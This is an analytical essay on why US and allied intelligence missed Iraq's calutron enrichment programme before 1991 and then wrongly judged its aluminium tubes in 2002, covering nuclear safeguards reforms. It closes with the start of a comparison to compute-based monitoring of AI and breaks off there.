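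After invading Kuwait, Iraq turned to its reactor fuel instead. Its leaders wanted a bomb within six months. After Kamel defected in 1995, Iraqi officials told the IAEA that he had started this crash programme, and that its first part, recovering the highly enriched uranium and turning it into metal, was due to finish by April 1991. It was convenient for them to blame a man who had fled, but they supplied documents to support their statement that all the work was behind schedule when the bombing stopped it. The Iraq Survey Group lists weaknesses in recovering the uranium, enriching it further and designing the weapon. Iraq planned to use fifty centrifuges for the further enrichment but had only one machine working on a test stand.

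Albright thought that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device from the safeguarded fuel before the summer or the end of 1991, and that a missile warhead would have taken significantly longer. The decision to take the fuel also suggests that the calutrons at Tarmiya were not close to producing. It was an open breach of safeguards that IAEA inspectors could easily detect, and Iraq would have had much less reason to risk it if they had been.

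Davis and Kay's estimate of 18 to 30 months for material that Iraq made itself gives a date between mid-1992 and mid-1993, if they were counting from the start of the war. Albright's earliest dates were nearly the same, but for these he assumed that the separators met their design targets and that only the known delays applied. He added at least a year or two for faults in the machines. In 1991 he and Hibbs had thought Iraq might have a usable arsenal in two or three years, so the documents made him less alarmed.

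Despite the problems she found in the programme, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it would most likely have produced nuclear weapons during the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans, another political scientist, counts six countries that have started dedicated weapons projects since 1970 and failed, and considers Iraq the only one of them that made much progress.

In November 1989, a majority of American intelligence agencies forecast an Iraqi nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s. If Albright and Braut-Hegghammer are right, that forecast was fairly accurate, although the agencies did not know about the calutrons.

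## Competing explanations of the failure

Even if the American forecast of November 1989 was about right, the agencies behind it had missed Iraq's main enrichment programme and most of its nuclear sites. Officials, inspectors and critics have blamed what analysts expected, how little there was to see, the limits on inspectors, and American policy towards Iraq. Several of these explanations are partly true. One test of each is whether it also explains why the agencies missed much of Iraq's centrifuge work, even though they were looking for it.

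### Analysts expected centrifuges

The British forecast of September 1990 assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant, and specialists who suspected that the Rochester vacuum pumps were for enrichment did not think of calutrons.

Analysts made the mistake of forecasting as if Iraq would use only one enrichment method. Centrifuges were the reasonable single guess because Pakistan had recently enriched uranium with them, Iraqi buyers were looking for centrifuge parts across Europe, and no country was known to have relied on calutrons for bomb material since the 1940s. Iraq was in fact pursuing centrifuges. But the Manhattan Project had run several methods side by side because its managers did not know which would work, and Iraq had the same reason to do so.

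Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country is working on two routes to bomb material and analysts can see only one. They correctly give that route a 10 per cent chance of success within five years. The hidden route has a 30 per cent chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent, but the analysts report 10 per cent. Studying the visible route more closely would hardly help. If they found that it was twice as promising as they had thought, they would report 20 per cent when the true figure was 44 per cent.

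Real programmes are not independent. Iraq's calutron and centrifuge groups, for example, competed for money, staff and favour. But the combined chance must still be between 30 per cent, the chance of the unseen route alone, and 40 per cent, the sum of the two chances, so the analysts' estimate would be far too low anywhere in that range.

The expectation of centrifuges therefore explains the wrong date well, but it explains less well why the agencies missed sites and equipment. In September 1991 the New York Times listed parts of the Iraqi programme that had been unknown before the war, including foreign-made machine tools for making centrifuges as well as the calutron parts. The agencies had also missed the centrifuge site at Furat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors Find Secret Iraqi Center*, they failed to identify the importance of the bomb-design centre, evidently Al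 Atheer, and aircraft bombed it only lightly. A bomb programme needs a design laboratory whatever the source of its uranium, so a mistake about enrichment cannot explain why the agencies overlooked the centre's importance.

### Calutrons looked obsolete

Analysts who expected centrifuges could still have kept calutrons on a list of things to check, but few did, because they thought no modern state would bother with them. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, an opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times in the summer of 1991, blamed this assumption. It argued that intelligence agencies and academic specialists had "their collective eye on modern methods" while Iraq went back to the first one that had worked. The article also pointed out that a 1958 book described the equipment and the problems its designers had met, and that vacuum pumps which had seemed gigantic in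 1945 had become ordinary industrial goods.

He was right that the method had become easier to attempt, but he overestimated what Iraq had achieved with it. He suggested that Iraq might already have made massive amounts of enriched uranium and that, without the war, it would have tested a bomb before the end of 1991. The production records support neither claim.

Davis and Kay give a more technical version of the argument. Iraqi engineers had added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-controlled manufacturing to the wartime design, which made the machines more reliable and reduced their downtime. Davis and Kay say that the machines could now run more than half the time, and that an important reason agencies and experts misjudged the method was that they did not allow for such gains.

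Later evidence has weakened this argument. A figure above 50 per cent matches Iraq's target for Tarmiya, but the machines there and at Tuwaitha fell well short of it. An enrichment expert said in 1991 that calutrons had improved only gradually since the Manhattan Project, without a dramatic increase in output. An analyst who had followed every improvement would still have thought calutrons a poor way to make bomb material, and the evidence from Tarmiya supports that view.

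Because calutrons were a poor method, the analysts wrongly assumed that nobody would choose them. They judged calutrons by output and cost, while Iraq's planners also considered what they could build themselves. Some knowledge of what Iraq could and could not make might have corrected this assumption, whereas better knowledge of modern electronics would not have.

A second assumption seems to have made agencies more comfortable with the first. They believed that satellites would reveal a calutron plant early, because such plants are large and use a great deal of electricity. Agencies that thought the method was useless, and that its use would be obvious, would have had little reason to look for it.

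The strongest evidence for this explanation is that independent experts overlooked calutrons too. The attitude also persisted after the discovery. In 1996 the organisers of a scientific conference on electromagnetic separation declined a paper about Iraq's calutrons, according to its co-author, because it dealt mostly with old technologies.

### Few signs, and what silence was worth

Other explanations put less blame on the analysts. Calutron equipment was not on any control list, so purchases left few records for them to examine. The plants had also barely started, so there was little heat to detect. One American intelligence official said in 1991 that either the agencies had "really screwed up and missed it" or the Iraqis "just didn't get that far".

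The lack of heat is a fair excuse for missing one kind of sign, but it doesn't cover the halls, the chemical buildings or the substation, which were standing before the war and which a satellite could photograph. Photographs would not have settled the matter, partly because Iraq had tried to confuse anyone who studied them. Kay later wrote that it had buried the power lines, put buildings inside other buildings at Tuwaitha and reduced emissions at both sites. Even so, it was strange for the agencies to have no good explanation for a plant that cost 2 to 3 billion dollars.

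For much of the 1980s, Western governments heard little about Iraq's nuclear work that worried them. How much they should have relied on this lack of warning depends on what their sources could detect.

Take another invented case. An analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a secret enrichment programme, and that any such programme has an 80 per cent chance of using centrifuges. Among 100 countries like this one, 40 would have centrifuge programmes, 10 would be using something else and 50 would have no programme. The analyst's monitoring system catches 70 per cent of centrifuge programmes and 5 per cent of the others, and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the possibilities that remain are:

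| | Before | After the system reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge programme | 40 | 40 × 0.30 = 12 |
| Programme using another method | 10 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| No programme | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 71.5 |

The chance of a programme has fallen from 50 per cent to 30 per cent (21.5 / 71.5). An analyst who believed that the system caught 70 per cent of all programmes, whatever the method, would have put it at 23 per cent. The mix of methods within the remaining risk has changed more. Other methods made up 20 per cent of that risk before the silence and now make up 44 per cent (9.5 / 21.5). The chance that the country is using one of them has risen from 10 per cent to 13, because the silence has ruled out many of the alternatives. An analyst who hears nothing from a system built to find centrifuges should therefore spend more time on other methods.

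Iraq began its centrifuge work only in 1987. Calutrons were its main effort for about five years before that, so even the best monitoring for centrifuges would have found nothing.

### Inspectors saw only what Iraq declared

Critics blamed the IAEA for missing calutrons at Tuwaitha, where its inspectors checked only declared material. According to Hamza, staff there led the inspectors along fixed paths that kept the secret buildings out of view, and spent days beforehand rehearsing answers to likely questions. An Iraqi physicist had also served as an IAEA inspector, so the staff knew how visits worked. The agency learned of many of the site's buildings only when it received aerial photographs after the war.

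These limits explain why the inspectors failed, but they do not directly explain why national intelligence agencies did, because no treaty restricted where those agencies could look. The two failures reinforced each other. The IAEA needed a lead from a government before it would ask for a special inspection, and governments had no lead partly because nobody who reported to them had been inside the buildings. Wider legal powers alone would not have been enough to solve this problem.

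The inspectors also missed some activity within their reach. Iraq secretly made plutonium in a safeguarded reactor, and it also extracted about three grams of plutonium from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards.

### Nobody on the inside

The calutrons came to light within weeks of one engineer's escape. Thousands of people had worked on the nuclear programme for years before that, and apparently none of them had told a Western government about its main method of enriching uranium.

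Relying on Iraqi staff helped keep the calutron programme secret. According to the digest *IAEA To Transfer Batch Of Enriched Iraqi Uranium To Russia*, Iraqis developed almost all the calutron equipment themselves, while the centrifuge programme relied largely on German technology, materials and experts. Foreign experts go home, where officials and journalists can question them, as they questioned Bruno Stemmler. Iraqi engineers faced severe punishment for disloyalty, and their families were within the government's reach.

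Western governments may have missed chances to learn about the programme. By one account, about 400 Iraqis trained in France and Italy, and officials there never approached them about their work. Hamza said that nearly all the programme's later leaders had trained abroad. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited Iraq in 1982, described another chance in a 1991 article, which Gsponer quotes. Jaffar wanted to borrow samples of separated isotopes from Oak Ridge for nuclear physics research, and Wilson took the request to the US Department of Energy. Wilson thought the loan could have come with a scientific collaborator, who would be free to report to any intelligence agency. The department refused, he wrote, because no American official wanted to appear to be helping the Iraqis.

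Wilson told this story after the calutrons had become public, and a visiting scientist would probably have seen only what Jaffar wanted him to see. In 1982 Wilson had become convinced that Iraq was not making bombs at its publicly known facilities. He may well have been right, but he could not infer from this what Iraq was doing elsewhere.

Lack of human sources is the only explanation that has been tested by something like an experiment. In spring 1991 Western officials gained one informant, and specialists who had thought it absurd that Iraq would use calutrons soon accepted that it had. Satellite coverage and the inspectors' first visit improved the evidence at about the same time, so the informant was not the only cause of the change. Still, Rashdiya, which no early defector described, stayed hidden for longer, which also suggests that human sources mattered.

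### The American tilt towards Iraq

The United States increasingly favoured Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. In 1982 the State Department took Iraq off its list of countries that supported terrorism. Some Commerce Department officials later said this left them without authority to block most of the sales to Iraq that critics complained about. Davis and Kay suggest that US support for Iraq and the IAEA's annoyance with Israel after the Osirak raid may have made things easier for Iraq.

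The director of the Wisconsin Project went much further, telling a congressional committee that the American and West German governments "knew what was going on, but chose not to stop it". He was talking about exports that could help Iraq to make weapons, and he had a good deal of evidence about those, including the Commerce Department's own list of licences. But the licences are not evidence that anyone in Washington knew what Tarmiya was for, because a government can tolerate suspicious exports without knowing about a calutron plant.

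The timing also counts against the tilt as a main cause. The tilt ended, at the latest, when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. American agencies then had more than five months to find nuclear targets for a president who wanted them destroyed, but on the eve of the bombing their list still had only two. American analysts are also not usually inclined to play down such dangers. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who found that American intelligence had overestimated nuclear threats for decades.

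The American tilt towards Iraq could still have done harm that was impossible to repair in five months. Recruiting informants takes years, and a government that wants good relations with a country has less reason to try. The United States had also been passing satellite intelligence to Baghdad to help its army against Iran. Iraqi officials could learn from it what American satellites saw and infer how to mislead American analysts. This would help explain why Iraq hid its power lines so carefully, though no Iraqi engineer is on record as saying so.

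### Was the programme knowable?

Some people think anyone willing to look could have found the evidence. They can point to the 1982 Los Alamos report on the kind of country that might be drawn to calutrons. Iraq fitted the description, and after the Osirak raid it had a motive as well. Los Alamos belonged to the Department of Energy, so one of the departments that wrote the 1989 estimate had access to the idea.

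Iraq was missing from the report's list of twenty countries, but a list of past research could hardly have included it, because Iraq was only starting its experiments at about that time. The list could mislead a reader who used it to decide which countries to worry about, since a country hiding its work would be the least likely to appear. The report's description of a suitable country was more useful. Acting on it would have meant listing the countries that fitted it and finding out what each was building and buying, and there is no sign that anyone did so.

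American specialists had considered the possibility earlier. Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, cites unpublished American studies from the late 1970s which concluded that a country could use calutrons in a secret weapons programme to enrich uranium that was already slightly enriched. Persiani, in *Non-proliferation Aspects of Commercial Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a paper from the Argonne National Laboratory, treats low-technology electromagnetic plants as one way to upgrade material from commercial reactor fuel. Iraq considered almost the same plan in 1987, when its study of Tarmiya assumed a supply of slightly enriched uranium. But the public papers about these studies appeared only after the Gulf War.

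Gsponer's own claim is more specific than any of these warnings because it concerns Iraq. He claims that the Iraqi visit to CERN in 1979 revealed the calutrons. In 1995 and 1996, after the story appeared in a Geneva newspaper, he invited 22 people, including Jaffar, to comment on a long report about it. Four sent substantial replies.

The most hostile reaction came before that review. After reading the newspaper, Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote a letter calling Gsponer's stories of military use of CERN "pure invention" and saying that Jaffar had had no military motives or connections while he worked there. CERN's director general also objected. Gsponer answered that an Iraqi officer had belonged to the same research collaboration as Jaffar, but by his own account an Israeli officer had too, so this is poor evidence about Jaffar's motives. Steinberger, however, was defending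 his laboratory and a former colleague. Even if he was right that CERN did no military work, an Iraqi engineer could still have come to ask about a magnet.

Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, took the report seriously. He sent it to experts at two American laboratories, added some of Gsponer's questions to his team's list for Iraq, and promised to show Gsponer part of Iraq's declaration. He died in 1997 before doing so, and his successor did not reply. Robert Mozley, a physicist at Stanford, pointed Gsponer to the earlier American studies. Isaac Chavet, who had worked on Israel's separators, sent him technical details and encouragement. Stephan Klement, a lawyer trained in physics, later wrote a paper with Gsponer. None of them is reported to have confirmed the 1979 episode from his own knowledge.

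Gsponer cites in support a 1999 interview in which Hamza said that Iraq had looked for magnet design software in the 1970s, and that Jaffar had brought CERN's collection home with him in 1974. Hamza exaggerated on other subjects, but he had less to gain from doing so here. Gsponer also guesses that Jaffar requested isotopes to form a link with Oak Ridge, where some of the wartime calutrons were still running. Wilson instead saw an ordinary research project using isotopes of no conceivable use in a bomb.

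Gsponer probably did suspect Iraq, since the newspaper describes a 1980 paper that named the country, 11 years before the discoveries of 1991. But a suspicion based on one set of questions was a weak lead, because physicists want large magnets for many purposes. According to Erkman and colleagues, Gsponer also stopped mentioning Iraq in public after experts warned him that doing so could endanger him and his former colleagues. By the time Iraq was building Tarmiya, he was no longer giving the warning.

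He and his co-authors conclude that Western governments must have known about the programme and found it useful. They point out that President Bush announced the destruction of Iraq's "nuclear bomb potential" as a war aim on 16 January 1991, which seems odd if his agencies knew so little. But the reactor fuel, the centrifuge purchases and the capacitors were reason enough for that speech. If officials had known what Tarmiya was, their planners would have had every reason to target it on the first night.

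Even after the war, when inspectors could go anywhere, they needed many years and many reassessments to uncover the main parts of the programme, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. A well-informed analyst before 1991 could have known that calutrons were possible and that Iraq was a good candidate. To identify Tarmiya, the analyst would also have needed an informant or a deliberate search through uncontrolled purchases such as the Finnish copper.

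### How much the fixation explains

If the agencies had been open to every enrichment method in 1989 but had the same sources, they would have given a wider range of dates and admitted more doubt. They might have followed up the vacuum pumps, and perhaps the copper. But they would still have had no informant, no inspectors in the right buildings and very few records of calutron purchases, so they would probably not have identified Tarmiya before the war.

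If the agencies had kept all their assumptions but received the defector two years earlier, they would probably have found the programme. Some in the agencies would have doubted him, and he would have exaggerated the amount of uranium. But he could have named Tarmiya, and satellites could then have watched a particular building for a particular purpose.

The lack of an inside source therefore ranks first, and the narrow rights of IAEA inspectors made it worse. It also explains why the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer were missed, which a fixation on centrifuges cannot. The dismissal of calutrons, together with the expectation of centrifuges, ranks second. It explains why analysts did not look for a second method and why the British dates depended on centrifuges, but only part of why they found so little. The gap in the control lists comes close behind, because it gave analysts evidence that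 seemed to confirm what they already believed. Iraq's concealment and the early state of the plants made detection harder but not impossible. The American tilt toward Iraq probably led to some missed opportunities in the 1980s. The neglect of modern electronics mattered least, since the gains were mostly theoretical.

This order would change if the unconfirmed story about calutron particles on the released hostages were true. If analysts had this direct clue to the method before the bombing and set it aside because they thought nobody would build a calutron, their assumptions would be the main reason the agencies failed.

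## What changed after 1991, and the opposite error in 2002

After inspectors exposed the calutrons, governments put more goods under export control and gave the IAEA new ways to look for undeclared work. American analysts also became much more suspicious of Iraq. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies reported that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, mainly because it had ordered aluminium tubes. Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets, and its nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

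### Export controls on dual-use goods

In March 1991 the Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first full meeting since 1978. In Warsaw in 1992, its members agreed to require export licences for about 65 dual-use items. The list covers goods for several enrichment methods, including electromagnetic separators, some kinds of vacuum pump and power supply, machine tools, and high-strength aluminium tubes. Members promise to refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer will use the item in a secret nuclear programme. They also tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer refused in Germany cannot quietly place the same order in Switzerland.

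The list filled much of the gap in the records that had helped to hide the calutrons. But it covers only particular goods of a particular quality, so a buyer can order something slightly worse, as Iraq did with graphite. It also omits copper conductor like that Iraq ordered from Finland. The rules bind only the group's members. Into the early 2000s, a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member.

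### Traces, and buildings nobody had declared

Processing uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles, which settle on walls and equipment and can survive ordinary cleaning. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles. The results can show whether anyone has handled enriched uranium in the building and how enriched it was. They can sometimes show the enrichment method too, which is why inspectors had looked for traces of calutrons in Iraq. In 1992 samples from North Korea contradicted its claim to have separated plutonium only once. The IAEA's board approved wider use of the technique in 1995.

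Sampling gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on a government's word, but they have to reach the right building before anyone has cleaned it thoroughly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* describes a 2012 dispute over Parchin, an Iranian military site where the IAEA suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused to let inspectors in while carrying out "substantial" landscaping, which the agency said undermined its ability to find traces.

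In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of ordinary safeguards. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its enrichment research even if no uranium is involved, its factories for enrichment equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. The protocol specifically lists the manufacture of electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask to enter these places, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two, and can take samples there.

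If the protocol had applied to Iraq in the 1980s, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings where engineers were testing calutrons. Iraq would probably have lied about them or moved the work elsewhere, but it would have run a greater risk of being caught than under the old rules. The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but a government with something to hide can decline to join.

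### How three later sites came to light

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. A few months later the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite photographs to identify it as a centrifuge plant. The rules Iran had accepted required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the IAEA had asked states to report plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran had not yet agreed. Environmental sampling then helped inspectors find enriched uranium particles in 2003 at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

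Syria built a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite photographs but could not tell what it was. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, and in September it bombed the reactor. Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building by the time IAEA inspectors arrived the next year, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

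In November 2010 North Korea revealed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, by showing about 2,000 machines to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. It had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the year before and installed the machines in an existing building at a fuel plant that the inspectors used to visit.

An exile group, secretly obtained photographs and a government's own decision exposed the three sites, much as a defector had exposed the calutrons. Inspections started none of these discoveries and mattered more afterwards, when inspectors could prove what had happened at the sites. However, none of the three countries had the Additional Protocol in force when its site came to light, so these cases cannot show how well the protocol works where states accept it. Inspectors can also be kept out of known sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume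 at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in June 2025, and according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

### From surprise to suspicion

The presidential Robb-Silberman commission of 2005 traced the error of 2002 to 1991. Its *Case Study* says the discovery that Iraq had hidden such a large programme was humbling and had a major influence on American estimates for years afterwards.

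The JAEIC, the committee that had reaffirmed the late dates in November 1990, wrote in 1994 that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret. It thought that Iraq had not yet begun, would most likely choose centrifuges, and would work hard to conceal them. Centrifuges were a better guess than in 1990, because bombers had wrecked the calutron plants, the method was no longer a secret, and centrifuges are easier to hide. But analysts were again mostly looking for one method, and if they didn't find it, they could now explain that as successful concealment.

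For several years the agencies still acknowledged how little they knew. In 1997 the JAEIC judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. Six years after the war, the committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, but it could not say whether the five to seven years had already begun. Inspectors left in 1998 after Saddam Hussein prevented them from doing their work, and the next year the JAEIC noted that Iraq had a better opportunity to work in secret. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart the programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, judged that their picture of the nuclear programme had been generally accurate until 2002. The suspicions of the 1990s therefore did not cause the 2002 error by themselves, but they made analysts ready to accept a piece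 of evidence that seemed to confirm them.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2000 Iraq ordered tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes from a Chinese manufacturer through a company in Jordan. The director of the Australian firm that handled the order alerted Australian intelligence, which told the Americans. They followed a shipment from China until it was stopped in Jordan in 2001, and intelligence agencies received samples. A decade earlier, Finnish copper and European iron had reached the calutron builders without anyone raising an alarm. This time the monitoring worked, but the agencies still had to decide what the tubes were for.

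The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the American authority on conventional weapons, advised that they were poor choices for rocket bodies. That advice made the CIA more confident. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes unsuitable for centrifuges without modification and more likely meant for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already had. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated that agreement as evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, although it showed only that the use was possible.

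In October 2002 a new National Intelligence Estimate said, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies that handled intercepted communications and satellite images sided with the CIA on the tubes. The main positions were:

| Body | What the tubes were for | Whether Iraq was rebuilding its programme |
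|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | More likely rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | More likely rockets | At most a limited effort |
| IAEA, after inspections resumed | Probably rockets | No sign of it by March 2003 |

The Department of Energy and the State Department's bureau had also been the more cautious agencies in the 1989 estimate. In 2002 the Department of Energy, oddly, rejected the main evidence but accepted the conclusion. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which the IAEA later found to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts told the commission that the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding.

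The case for rockets was strong, and much of it was available at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used that alloy in rockets. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket tubes in August 2001, but the Ground Intelligence Center's two main rocket analysts said they did not know these dimensions. Iraq's rocket was probably a copy of an Italian one, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

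The CIA had noticed that the tubes were far from ideal for enrichment. Its analysts answered that Iraq would probably build what it could rather than the best design, and that old-fashioned aluminium centrifuges were the only kind it had made without extensive foreign help. This was the lesson of the calutrons, which Western specialists had dismissed as inefficient. The lesson was good, but it could make almost any unsuitable part look like evidence of a weapons programme. Analysts also needed to check the part against its other possible uses, which the agency declined to do.

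Analysts misread other evidence in the same direction. The estimate cited a planned magnet factory and said its staff had worked on Iraq's centrifuges before 1991, but they had worked on the calutrons. The estimate also said that Iraq was paying a high price for the tubes, up to 17.50 dollars each. An American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy 19.27 dollars for tubes made to looser standards.

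After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. But it also found that Iraq had asked for very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones from its own factories for the same rocket. The group thought this was largely because engineers were afraid of their minister and tightened the specifications to look effective or to make the rockets fly straighter.

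### When silence counted as hiding

The Robb-Silberman commission thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had hidden weapons programmes before, but criticised them for turning that suspicion into a presumption and requiring proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The CIA called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a cover story, and when the agencies found little, it attributed this partly to Iraq's skill at hiding. By 2002, according to the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, analysts feared that they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

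An analyst who learns that a country hides things well should give less weight to finding nothing, but should still give it some. If a suspicious purchase would raise the estimated chance of a programme, then finding none must lower it, because the starting estimate is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an analyst puts the chance at 50 per cent, expects a suspicious purchase to turn up one time in five, and would then go to 70 per cent. If nothing turns up, the estimate has to fall to 45 per cent, since 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50. With a very poor monitoring system it might fall only to 49. An analyst who counts both the purchase and its absence as evidence for a programme has reasoned wrongly, whether or not Iraq had one.

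The same reasoning applies to the tubes' match with the declared rockets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst starts out 80 per cent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. If they are for rockets, they will certainly match the rockets. If they are for centrifuges, they might match by coincidence or as a disguise, say one time in ten. Of 100 cases, 20 would be matching rocket tubes and 8 would be matching centrifuge tubes, so the chance of centrifuges falls to 8 in 28, or 29 per cent. An analyst could stay at 80 per cent only by assuming that Iraq would always disguise its centrifuge tubes as parts for this rocket. Jaffar later told American interviewers that such a disguise would have been little use, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

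An order for such tubes can point to a real centrifuge programme. In 2003 European authorities stopped a shipment of strong aluminium tubes bound for North Korea, which did turn out to have centrifuges. The purchase alone could not show whether either country was building centrifuges, and the tubes Iraq ordered had another well-documented use.

### How the CIA explained its mistake

The CIA's own review, *Misreading Intentions*, dated January 2006, covers the same years from the Iraqi side. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University, published it with large parts redacted, after a request that took almost six years.

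According to passages printed by Time, Iraq's leaders seem to have panicked when the first inspections proved more intrusive than they expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, and the evidence of it, so they could not later prove that the weapons were gone. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, they feared he would reveal what was still hidden and switched to a policy of disclosure. SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), a reprint of the published document's introduction, quotes the CIA's judgement that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995.

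Analysts took the new disclosures as proof that Iraq had been lying and could still be hiding more, so they looked harder. Iraqi leaders, who had expected credit for telling the truth, decided that the inspections were political and would never lead to the end of sanctions. They then obstructed the inspections, which made analysts more suspicious. The review says that once a country has proved "an effective deceiver", that knowledge strongly influences whoever is watching it.

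The analysts had some reason to distrust Iraq, even on the nuclear programme. According to the commission, Iraq largely declared its old centrifuge work after 1995 but never gave the IAEA a full set of the documents it had obtained from German engineers. However, withholding old documents is very different from running a programme, and analysts seem to have spent little time on innocent explanations for Iraq's behaviour. The review faults them for concentrating on weapons, which mattered most to Americans, rather than on what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, such as its reputation and its security.

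### Spies, analysts or politicians

In remarks published by CBS News, Michael Morell, who became deputy director of the CIA, mainly blamed the failure to collect intelligence. He argued that the analysts could not have gone wrong if collectors had discovered what Saddam had done. This is probably true, and it resembles the case for blaming the failure of 1991 on the lack of an informant. But Morell was a career analyst himself, and his argument works less well for the tubes. The commission concluded that their purpose was a technical question whose answer was "known or knowable". Analysts could have a tube measured and compared with a rocket without a spy in Baghdad.

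Many of the analysts who judged the tubes were specialists in weapons proliferation. Thomas Fingar, who later led the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the journalist Porter that such specialists tended to assume the malign explanation was the most likely, while experts on the region considered a wider range of explanations. Fingar's bureau was among the dissenters, so he had some reason to favour its approach.

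The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American policy towards Iraq after 1991, objects that the commission never examined how politicians used the intelligence. It argues that successive governments had made Iraq their leading "rogue state" and wanted to remove Saddam, so officials focused on the few things inspectors could not account for and never seriously considered that the IAEA had succeeded in dismantling the programme. The study acknowledges that many documents are still secret. But political aims could have influenced officials in this way without anyone ordering analysts to change their judgements, and the Department of Energy's reluctance to contradict the case for war suggests that they sometimes did.

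The public also heard less about the doubts. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate of October 2002 with the version that the CIA released a week before Congress was to vote on the war, and found striking differences. Members of Congress who read only the public version were less able to judge how uncertain the agencies were.

In a 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted a nuclear weapons effort in the autumn of 2003, contrary to what many in Washington had long assumed. Bruce Riedel, a CIA veteran, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Iraqi experience had changed how analysts wrote such estimates. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, was less confident about the politicians, who he said took the clean-up at Parchin as evidence of a current weapons programme when Iran might have been removing the traces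 of an old one.

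## AI monitoring by compute, and gains that come by other means

Nuclear monitors now combine export records, particle samples, satellite photographs and inspections. Governments that want to oversee advanced AI rely much more on one indicator, the computing power that goes into a system.

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a long list of numbers called parameters. In training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4, released four years later, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. GPT-4 was also far more capable. Other developers got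 similar gains in capability from more compute, so governments began to use training compute as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous.

### Why compute is easy to watch

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute suits regulators better than data or algorithms. A large training run needs a lot of equipment and electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can stop someone buying chips but can hardly stop them reading a published method. And compute is a quantity, so a law can set a limit on it. Belfield adds that regulators can ask about compute before a developer trains a model, but often learn what the model can do only afterwards.

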